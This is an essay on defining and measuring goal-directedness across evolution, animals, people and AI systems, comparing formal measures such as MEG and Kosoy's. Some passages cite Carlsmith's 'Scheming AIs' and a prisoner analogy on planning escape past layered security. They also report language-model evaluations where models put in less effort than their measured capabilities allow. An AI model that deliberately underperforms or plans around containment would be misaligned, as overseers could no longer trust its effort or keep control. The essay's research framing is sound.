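We can explain the fly by saying that each gene is trying to outcompete its rivals. But genes don't adjust their behaviour to circumstances as organisms do, so Wilson objects that their agency is very thin. Wilson would rather relax the demand for unity, since people have conflicting motives too, and say that an organism "tolerates" a gene that harms it. This keeps the organism as the agent but explains little, because we could say the same about any harmful trait.

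Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for which biological things are candidates for having goals. We imagine removing the thing and putting it back at random in its normal environment, then ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. A human gene generally couldn't, because cells copy DNA only from certain starting points and the gene alone doesn't contain one. Most organisms pass, and so do beehives, which beekeepers move routinely. Some stretches of DNA, called autonomous retrotransposons, also pass, because they code for the machinery that copies them into other parts of the genome. It is hard to see how the test could apply to evolution, since there is nothing to remove and put back. Bourrat and Barron allow that evolutionary trends might be directed at something without any agent pursuing it.

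The simplest conclusion is that evolution has no goal, since it would be difficult to say what the goal was. The fly's sperm count rules out the fitness of organisms as a general answer. Copying genes fits better, but rival variants can't all succeed, so evolution would have as many conflicting goals as there are variants.

### Real, useful or projected?

Okasha asks whether talk of goals in biology states facts, serves as a useful fiction, or projects human psychology onto nature, and gives different answers for different uses. The broadest use covers tadpoles turning into frogs, bodies regulating their temperature, salmon returning to their home streams and people writing articles. The mechanisms are so different that understanding one doesn't help us understand the others. Perhaps these cases are alike only in seeming purposeful to us. Okasha thinks goal-directedness is a real property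 of them all only if they share an internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the end state that helps bring that state about.

Okasha thinks animals sometimes act on beliefs and desires. Scrub jays, for instance, put off hiding food if other birds are watching. But experiments suggest that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view when they make long detours to reach prey, even though they seem to plan these detours in advance.

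In evolutionary explanations, goals are a useful fiction. A biologist may say that worker honeybees eat each other's eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead, although the bees have no such desire. The fiction is useful because the traits of most organisms mostly work together, which a list of what each trait is for would not show.

None of these justifications applies to evolution. A genome may carry information about what worked for an organism's ancestors, but it doesn't represent a state that the lineage is supposed to reach. Treating evolution as an agent can also make our predictions worse, as the sex ratio shows. So projection best explains why people so readily see a goal in evolution.

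### Plankton and people

We can now distinguish three claims: that evolution has a goal, that organisms have goals, and that traits have functions. A trait's function is roughly the effect that led selection to favour it, and a trait can have a function without having a goal, as a stag's antlers do.

Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, they can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, since they also respond to artificial light. Okasha thinks the function is probably something else that correlates with light, such as avoiding predators. In a lake the same movements achieve both, so we need artificial light to find out which one the plankton are following.

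Human contraception is a similar case to the plankton and the lamp. Sexual desire has the function of producing children, because our ancestors who felt it left more offspring. When contraception lets people have sex without having children, a great many do. Most people want children at some point, but hardly anyone wants what selection favoured, which is to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Someone with that goal would have little interest in adopting a child and a great deal in donating sperm or eggs.

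A definition that inferred people's goals from what selection favoured would therefore make a wrong-goal error about the agents we know best. Even if natural selection gave us the capacity to have goals, as Dennett holds, it doesn't follow that selection determines what those goals are. We also don't need to treat human goals as inexplicable. *Biological agency* criticizes the idea that natural selection, physiology and development can't explain the agency of organisms, but one can accept this criticism and still hold that people have goals.

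People who choose not to have children aren't defying evolution either, because it has no aim. If a strong wish for children is partly heritable, it may become more common now that contraception is widely available. The wish would then spread for the same reason type A spread among the plants.

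## Can someone with inconsistent aims be goal-directed?

People pursue goals if anything does, so a definition that excludes them has failed. But people are inconsistent. A smoker who wants to quit but lights up anyway is an extreme example, and most of us change our plans, put things off and fail at what we try to do. A definition has to allow for this without becoming so loose that everything satisfies it.

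### Three flats

Suppose Maria is choosing between three flats. She compares any two of them by asking which is better in more respects.

| Flat | Rent | Size | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and quiet, and C beats A on size and quiet. So Maria chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function u that explained these choices would need

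u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which would make A's utility greater than itself. No fixed utility function over the flats can do this, however complicated it is.

We can get round the problem by changing what counts as an outcome. Suppose we treat "getting A when the alternative was B" and "getting A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. Each of the six resulting outcomes then comes up in only one choice, so we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever Maria picks and 0 to whatever she rejects. But this method fits all eight possible ways of making these three choices, so we learn nothing about Maria from it. A utility function over whole histories is uninformative for the same reason.

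A definition that requires a fixed utility function over flats therefore gives a false negative, and one that allows any function over histories is trivial. Maria clearly wants a flat that is cheap, large and quiet. If we offer her a fourth flat that is worse than A in every respect, we can predict that she will prefer A. Her goals help us predict her choices even though they don't produce a ranking of the flats.

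Cycles like Maria's are not very common. *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six patterns of pairwise choice between three options that are consistent with a ranking. The other two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared the importance of their own motives two at a time, and could also call them equally important. On average, 4% of their sets of three comparisons were inconsistent, compared with about 52% expected from random answers. But only about 60% of the students were consistent throughout, so a definition that required perfect consistency would exclude the rest.

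Some of these inconsistencies may be slips. Someone with a consistent ranking who picks the wrong option one time in ten will produce a cycle in 9% of cases. But slips don't explain every cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that tiny worms, given three smells at certain doses, reliably preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Differences in taste between individual worms didn't explain this.

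### Letting the goal change

One way to repair the definition is to let a system have different goals at different times. Orseau and colleagues tried this in their grid world, where a triangle moves among four balloons. In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. A lower score again means a better prediction.

| Account of the triangle | Score |
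|---|---|
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.14 |
| Device | 64.49 |
| Agent that may switch goals | 30.30 |

The odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device if its goal has to stay fixed, but about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent if its goal can change. Requiring a fixed goal therefore gives a false negative just because the triangle's goal changed.

This freedom has a price, because an account that allows more possibilities has to give each of them a lower probability. The switching account gives the triangle a chance of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t. The probability that it never changes its goal in T steps is then

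1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

so even a single-minded triangle pays a penalty of ln(T + 1), or about 3.9 after 50 steps. A switch at step 20 costs about ln 21 for switching and ln 4 for picking one of the four goals, which adds up to about 4.4. Guessing a move at random costs only ln 4, or about 1.4. The new goal therefore has to predict at least four moves before it is worth assuming. If the triangle seemed to have a new goal at every step, random guessing would do better, which is why the account can't turn just any behaviour into goal pursuit.

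The account works well for someone who gives up medicine to study law. But it makes a change of goal about 90 times less likely at step 1,000 than at step 10, and people don't become more single-minded because someone has watched them for longer. It also leaves out the reasons for a change. Rajcic and Søgaard note that people keep updating their goals as their circumstances change, and someone who turns back from the shops because they left the oven on hasn't been inconsistent. Switching doesn't help much with Maria either. If we keep asking her about the three pairs in turn, we have to assign her a new ranking after every two choices, although nothing about her has changed.

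### Strange goals or bad planning?

Another repair is to allow for mistakes. We then need to work out which parts of someone's behaviour show what they want and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to tell the two apart.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and the planner p turns these values into a policy, complete with any biases. Suppose we know the person's policy π, which specifies what they would do in every situation, and we want to find pairs such that p(R) = π. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So if we assume nothing about how rational people are, their behaviour is compatible with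 any goal.

The obvious response is to choose the simplest pair, where a pair is simpler if a shorter computer program can produce it. Here are five explanations of the same smoker:

| What the smoker values | How the smoker chooses |
|---|---|
| Health, and to some extent smoking | Fairly sensibly, but with lapses |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores values |
| Doing exactly what the smoker does | Perfectly |
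| Avoiding exactly what the smoker does | As badly as possible |
| The opposite of the first row | Like the first row, but aiming for the opposite of what the smoker values |

Any pair has to contain enough information to work out the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The second, third and fourth explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest possible. The last explanation just adds two minus signs to the first. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a smoker who wants to be healthy from one who wants to be ill but is very bad at achieving it.

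Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since the sensible explanation could have the shortest program in a contrived one.

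Watching the smoker for longer doesn't help, because we already assumed we know the whole policy. Asking the smoker doesn't help by itself either, because saying "I want to quit" is also behaviour. It is evidence of wanting to quit only if we assume that people tend to say what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about what others want. A common assumption in machine learning is that mistakes are random and that worse ones are rarer. This rules out the explanation that the smoker wants to be ill, but it handles systematic mistakes badly. Someone who means to save for retirement but puts it off every month will look like someone who doesn't want to save.

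The formula in *Agents and Devices* has a similar problem. It averages over every error rate from 0 to 1, including rates at which the agent hardly ever makes the best move. Suppose one of the four moves is always best for reaching a certain balloon, and for 100 steps the triangle picks randomly among the other three. The agent mixture then scores about 116 or better, compared with 138.6 for random guessing, so the triangle would be classified as pursuing the balloon it avoids, a wrong-goal error. We can fix this by excluding error rates at which the best move is less likely than chance, but that is the kind of assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

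### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Perhaps we could find a person's goals by looking at how their mind works. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a mind might pursue goals. In "clean" goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the knowledge and reasoning that serve it, so changing the goal would redirect both. In "messy" goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, rules of thumb, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which of these are goals and which are skills.

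Carlsmith treats goal-directedness as a spectrum and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. We can often work out how to do a task we have never done before. But we may also have no desire for a cookie until we walk past the jar, and then take one without deciding to.

Goals and skills can also be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred cares about neither the animals nor the money, but loves the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because it horrifies him. If his goals were cleanly separate from his abilities, his compassion would not affect how well he did the job.

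A messy mind can still work well. For example, a bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, although the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrencies. A definition of goal-directedness that required an orderly mind would exclude many people when they are at their most skilful.

The internal-search definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* comes close to excluding humans. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans clearly fail it. People usually consider three or four options at most when making a decision, and most of the selection has already happened by then, because habits and rules of thumb produced those options. The brain may also have no explicit objective for comparing them.

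Someone objected that people do sometimes optimize explicitly, for example when they plan how to get out of debt. A commenter developed the point with three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol reads and socializes, but would walk out if she found the door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol has about a one in 100,000 chance of finding them all open. Bob can look for a way to make all five fail at once, so a prison architect should treat him like Alice, even though he resembles Carol psychologically.

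The example suggests that search needs to explain only part of what a system does. Most people meet this looser criterion, since they plan at least some of the time. But Bob still wants to escape while he is reading, and even Carol seems to want to leave. Search is better evidence of how formidable people are in pursuing a goal than of whether they have it.

### Trying and succeeding

A weak chess player can want to win as much as a strong one. *Focus* proposes a measure that allows for this. It is the distance between the system's policy and the closest policy that reinforcement learning could produce by rewarding the goal, including half-trained policies. The smaller the distance, the more focused the system is on the goal. A beginner can score highly by playing like a half-trained program.

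It is hard to decide how much training to require. With no training, every policy qualifies, because the training could have started from it. But requiring a program to have visited every position in Go would exclude beginners again, because such a program would be extremely good. Vague goals are also a problem, since someone trying to fetch bananas would count as fully focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". The post suggests giving less weight to goals that are easier to satisfy.

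Another commenter distinguished competence from effort. An agent that is good at searching for plans but stops early may get the same result as one that is bad at it but keeps going. To measure effort, we need to know what the agent could have done.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate this for language models. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

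GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its capabilities allow, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its capabilities.

In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. With four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres and a tower of the two tallest averages 17. Suppose a model can measure blocks well enough to average 16.8 but actually averages 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it is capable of, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and can average only 16.2 scores 1 if it reaches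 that average.

The measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the model can take any number of them. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 by about 0.2. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it can measure. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors like the model's to the real heights and stacking the two blocks with the largest estimated heights.

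Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or distracted it with a passage from Wikipedia. In the hardest version, the model also wasn't told the blocks' heights. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models on each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

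Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have reached it. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, didn't take them, and built poor towers. This may be comparable to the case of the smoker, who also acts against their own judgment.

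Long conversations don't fully explain the drop. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to do the whole task by themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

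These results show that success at a task doesn't reliably indicate effort. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose which towers to build, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness. However, a model that makes equally little effort on the small tasks and the large ones can still score 1, because the measure underestimates its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness, which is plausible but hard to check.

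They also measure only how hard a model tries to achieve the goal in its prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those aims, much as people put less effort into a task to save energy. A low score is therefore evidence that the model is weakly committed to the assigned goal, but it could still be strongly directed at something else.

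### Agents we can run again

We can give a language model the same task many times from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with a person. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses such repetitions to divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

If the right answer is 0 and a model always outputs 2, its bias is 2 and its variance is 0. If a second model outputs 2 half the time and −2 the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but only the first model is consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares failures that are mostly bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures that are mostly variance to industrial accidents.

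This is a good way to measure consistency, but it doesn't avoid the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. Someone who always underestimates how long a job will take is consistently wrong, but that doesn't mean they want to be late.

We can also look for the false beliefs behind a language model's mistakes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model receives a whole maze as text and has to reach a goal square one move at a time. In 7-by-7 mazes, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% in 15-by-15 mazes.

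The researchers trained a small network to decode, from the model's internal activity, a map of what the model represents in each square of the maze. The maps were right for roughly 70% of squares. They usually placed the model and the goal in about the right area, but were vague about walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best moves on these maps. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on a mistaken picture of the maze.

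The evidence for this is only suggestive. The maps predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real maze, in which about 87% of its moves were right. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes random moves more likely to look sensible.

When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association conflicted with the goal in its prompt.

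Language-model agents are therefore useful test cases, because their aims can come from at least two places. The prompt sets a goal that we can easily replace, while training may leave other tendencies that a new prompt doesn't remove. We don't know whether the attraction to keys is a second goal or only a habit. A version of the devaluation test used on rats could help us find out. If we told the model that touching the key would end the run in failure and it still went for the key, habit would be the better explanation.

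## Do formal measures settle the hard cases?

Formal measures of goal-directedness are attractive because people's intuitions about thermostats and plants differ, whereas a formula gives everyone the same answer if they describe the system in the same way. One of the most fully developed measures is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024.

### Scoring a mouse

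MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict a system by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. In the example of the mouse that finds cheese to its left or right, the utility function gives +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

We begin by listing every average utility the mouse could achieve, from −1 to +1, because we don't want to assume that it is good at getting cheese. For each average, we then find the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This amounts to assuming that the mouse reaches a certain level of success and nothing else about it. For a single decision, the resulting policies all have the form

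P(move) ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the move),

where β says how reliably the policy picks the better move. At β = 0 it moves at random, at very high β it almost never makes a mistake, and at negative β it tends to pick the worse move.

Finally, we take whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best, and compare it with random guessing:

MEG = average of [ln m(move) − ln(1/n)],

where m(move) is the probability that the policy gives to the move the mouse actually makes, and n is the number of moves available. For a system that makes several decisions, we add up the results.

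If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the policy that predicts it best does the same and has β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets ln ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, while one that moves at random scores 0.

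The score is best read as the strength of the evidence that a mouse is pursuing a goal. If the clumsy mouse goes the right way in eight trials out of ten, its moves are about 7 times as likely under the goal-based policy as under random guessing. Ten correct moves by the perfect mouse are 1,024 times as likely. A score of 0.19 therefore means that each of the clumsy mouse's moves is weaker evidence, not that it wants cheese about a quarter as much as the perfect mouse does.

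### Three properties and two odd verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties. First, the score stays the same if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number except zero, because the calculation uses the best β instead of one fixed in advance. If we fixed β at 1, the clumsy mouse would score 0.17 with utilities of +1 and −1 but −0.13 with +2 and −2, although both pairs express the same preference.

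Second, the score always lies between 0 and the sum of ln n over all decisions. It can't be negative because random guessing is always one of the candidate policies. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two moves, and 13.9 for ten choices between four moves. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so comparing the raw scores of a mouse and a chess engine is misleading.

The third property is that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. All policies then achieve the same average utility, so the most random of them is random guessing, and subtracting random guessing from itself gives zero.

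The first property lets us multiply the utility function by −1, which turns a preference for cheese into a preference for no cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69 with respect to the utility function that rewards getting it. Taken at face value, that is a wrong-goal error. MacDermott and colleagues noticed this and suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. The fleeing mouse would then score −0.69 for getting the cheese and +0.69 for avoiding it. They kept the unsigned version for simplicity, but the signed one seems clearly better.

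The other odd result arises when the utility function may refer to the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions that the policy takes. This is the triviality problem in another form. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting the utility function depend only on other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

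That restriction doesn't exclude the marble in the bowl. Suppose the bowl is full of thick oil, so the marble creeps to the bottom without overshooting. MEG allows us to treat any variable as a decision, so we can use the marble's direction, left or right, as the decision and its distance from the bottom as the target. The marble always moves in the direction that brings it closer, and scores 0.69 per step, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat scores equally well with temperature as the target.

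MEG compares the goal-based explanation only with random guessing, whereas Dennett's test compares it with a mechanical explanation, and we have a very good one for the marble. *Agents and Devices* includes that comparison. Because MEG doesn't, it gives a false positive for the marble unless the person applying it has already decided that marbles don't make decisions.

### Easier goals score lower

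MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to get to the top right. It receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else, and 30% of the time the wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would. They calculated the optimal policy for this task, then for versions in which the goal covered two, three and four squares.

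| Squares in the goal | MEG for the agent's real reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four agents pursue their goals as well as anything could, yet the score for the real reward falls by about half when the goal grows from one square to four. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. (The trend isn't perfect, since the score goes up slightly from three squares to four.)

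For the last column, the researchers used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicts each agent. The search can miss the best one, which is probably why it reached only 34.3 in the first row, where the real reward gets 37.8. In the other rows it beat the real reward by a wide margin. When the goal is larger, the agent always heads for the nearest part of it, so a utility function that rewards only the nearest squares predicts the agent better. The researchers calculated the agent's policy from the real reward, so we know what it was optimizing, but MEG still gives a higher score to a narrower goal, which is a mild wrong-goal error.

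The optimal agent in the original task scored 37.8, but one that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the same reward, and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. This is probably because MEG uses a model in which mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, while an agent that slips at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else. The measure can therefore give a very low score to a system that pursues its goal steadily but carries out its actions unreliably.

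### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy's measure looks at how much harder it is to describe a way of achieving a goal than to describe the goal. A policy π has a "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by ζ and U, satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

C is complexity, which combines a program's length with the time and memory it needs. D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs, ζ, depart from ζ₀, a standard starting point that favours simple environments. Far-fetched beliefs therefore lower the score.

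Suppose, for illustration, that the goal of winning at chess has a complexity of 200, beliefs about how the game works add 300, and the simplest program that plays as well as a certain engine has a complexity of 5,000. Then g is 4,500. If we instead invent a utility function that rewards the engine's exact moves, that function is about as complex as the engine and g is around zero, so the definition doesn't need a separate rule to exclude contrived goals.

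Time and memory matter because a very short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end, given enough time. Kosoy also describes a version that counts only program length, but no computer could run a policy that gets a perfect score under it.

This measure and MEG give very different results for the mouse. The policy "go towards the cheese" is about as simple as the goal "cheese is good", so even a perfect mouse has a g of roughly zero in this grid. The thermostat and the marble also score roughly zero. A chess table gets the same score as the engine it copies, because the score depends on the simplest policy that performs as well, regardless of how the table stores its moves.

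Kosoy's measure is good at excluding rocks and marbles, but it also gives low scores to simple animals that want food badly and to beginners at chess, whose play many simple programs could match. So "goal-directed intelligence" is a fair name for what it measures. The measure is also hard to apply, because scoring one policy means comparing it with every possible policy, and Kosoy lists calculating the score, g, as an open problem.

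### A yes-or-no test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This test gives a yes-or-no answer, not a score.

In their version of the example, the mouse is on ice. A quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Suppose we make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. Heading right then succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change should head left. The mouse passes the test if its policy changes in this way.

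A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test because, although it stops the water as well as anything could, it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that definitions based only on what a system actually does, including the one in *Agents and Devices*, may wrongly count such a rock as an agent.

The test can also separate ends from means. Suppose we make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. MEG can't make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome.

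They point out that a system with goals for next week must therefore also look goal-directed towards outcomes tomorrow. This is useful when evaluators can't wait a week for evidence. But someone who searches for the variable with the highest score may identify a means to the system's goal instead of the goal itself, and having longer-term goals can't raise a system's score.

A thermostat fails on its own but passes when considered together with its design process. If we replace the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

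This is hard to accept for a strong chess network. It may also be unfair, since a frozen policy often receives no information about the change, and Kenton and colleagues themselves require the system to be aware of it. A language model that reads about the change in its prompt could adapt without further training.

The MEG paper shares two authors with the earlier *Discovering Agents* and explains what they wanted to improve. The older test requires someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms" and the rest as ordinary events, but it gives no rule for doing so. The same mouse can count as an agent in a model with these labels and not in a model without them. MEG needs no labels, and it measures goal-directedness in degrees. Its main disadvantage is that it considers only the situations a system normally meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also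 calculating MEG in altered situations, which would combine the strengths of the two approaches.

### Grids without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG's definition of goal-directedness is too permissive "unless properly qualified". In one of their cases, the mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese, so a random walk is as good as any other strategy. They conclude that, under this definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

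We can check this by calculating the scores. Without cheese, the mouse gets −1 wherever it goes, so even a mouse that always turns left scores ln ½ − ln ½ = 0. The mouse with the black hole scores 0 by the same calculation. The stone has only one option, so it scores ln 1 − ln 1 = 0.

The third property guarantees these results, which are the opposite of what the charge implies. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the score of zero in a footnote, but reply that it is also the highest score available in a grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is correct but does not count against the measure, because a score of zero means that none of the behaviours is goal-directed towards the cheese.

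The reply would be a bigger problem for a measure that divides a system's performance by the best possible performance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the capability-relative measure of Everitt and colleagues might handle such cases better. But actual, random and best possible performance are the same in all three cases, so its formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

The empty grid shows that MEG is too strict. A hungry mouse that sniffs its way through the grid is looking for cheese even though there is none, just as a chemist can look for an element that doesn't exist, but MEG gives the mouse a score of zero. If we added trials so that cheese was present half the time, and the mouse always went to it, the score would be half of 0.69, or about 0.35. That is a better answer, but it depends on which trials we chose to add.

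Their objection about finer and coarser goals also holds, since in the original grid the perfect mouse scores 0.69 for every goal they list. Further trials can separate some of these goals. If we put cheddar on one side and brie on the other, a mouse that always picks the cheddar scores 0.69 for cheddar and 0 for cheese in general, because either move would have got it some cheese. But then we can ask whether it wants cheddar or only that brand of cheddar. The difficulty also arises in practice, since in the CliffWorld experiment MEG preferred a finer goal to the one the researchers knew was real.

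Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Each smells the cheese, observes the other's decision and moves at the same time as the other. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causation is circular, and they argue that measuring goal-directedness becomes computationally intractable. The example is slightly confused, because a mouse can't respond to a choice the other is still making. If each responds to the other's previous move instead, the circularity disappears. Their better point is that mice may bluff. A mouse that runs away from the cheese to mislead a rival looks exactly like one that dislikes cheese, at least until we have watched several moves.

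### Can a system draw its own boundary?

All these measures leave some choices to the person applying them. MEG can miss a goal entirely if nobody measures the right variable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it measures the evidence a set of variables provides, so a low score may mean only that the evidence is in other variables.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, want to take such choices away from the observer. They require three things of an agent:

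- **Individuality:** the system itself distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment, though not necessarily all the time.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity by its own norms or goals, so that it can succeed or fail by them.

They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Own boundary? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
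|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition improves on the 1943 energy requirement, which classified a soaring bird as passive. Barandiaran and colleagues count gliding as an action because the bird uses small wing movements to control how the wind carries it. Likewise, a person who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as a person who slips off it, but only the diver brought about the fall.

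They defend the first condition with a regress argument. If an agent has a boundary only because an observer draws one, then another observer has to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on forever. Some things must therefore draw their own, as a cell does when it builds and repairs its membrane. This is a reasonable argument that not every boundary depends on an observer, but it doesn't show that everything with a goal has to make its own boundary. The requirement also excludes ordinary thermostats and chess engines, as other theories modelled on organisms do.

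### Does agency depend on a reference frame?

Abel and colleagues base their argument on the same conditions, but split the last one into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that we can't apply any of the resulting four conditions without a reference frame.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person exploring a room with a stick. We can treat the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and which policy is optimal may depend on where we draw it. A wall doesn't seem to be the source of its own collapse when a wrecking ball hits it, but if we use a causal model to identify the source of an action, the answer depends on which variables the model includes. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A policy that always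 gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

The two papers address different questions about boundaries. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that an observer can draw a boundary anywhere, but their condition is about whether the system draws one for itself, which doesn't depend on where observers could draw others.

For goals, Abel and colleagues use the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We can say that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, and they ask what would make this goal meaningless when a working thermostat's goal is not.

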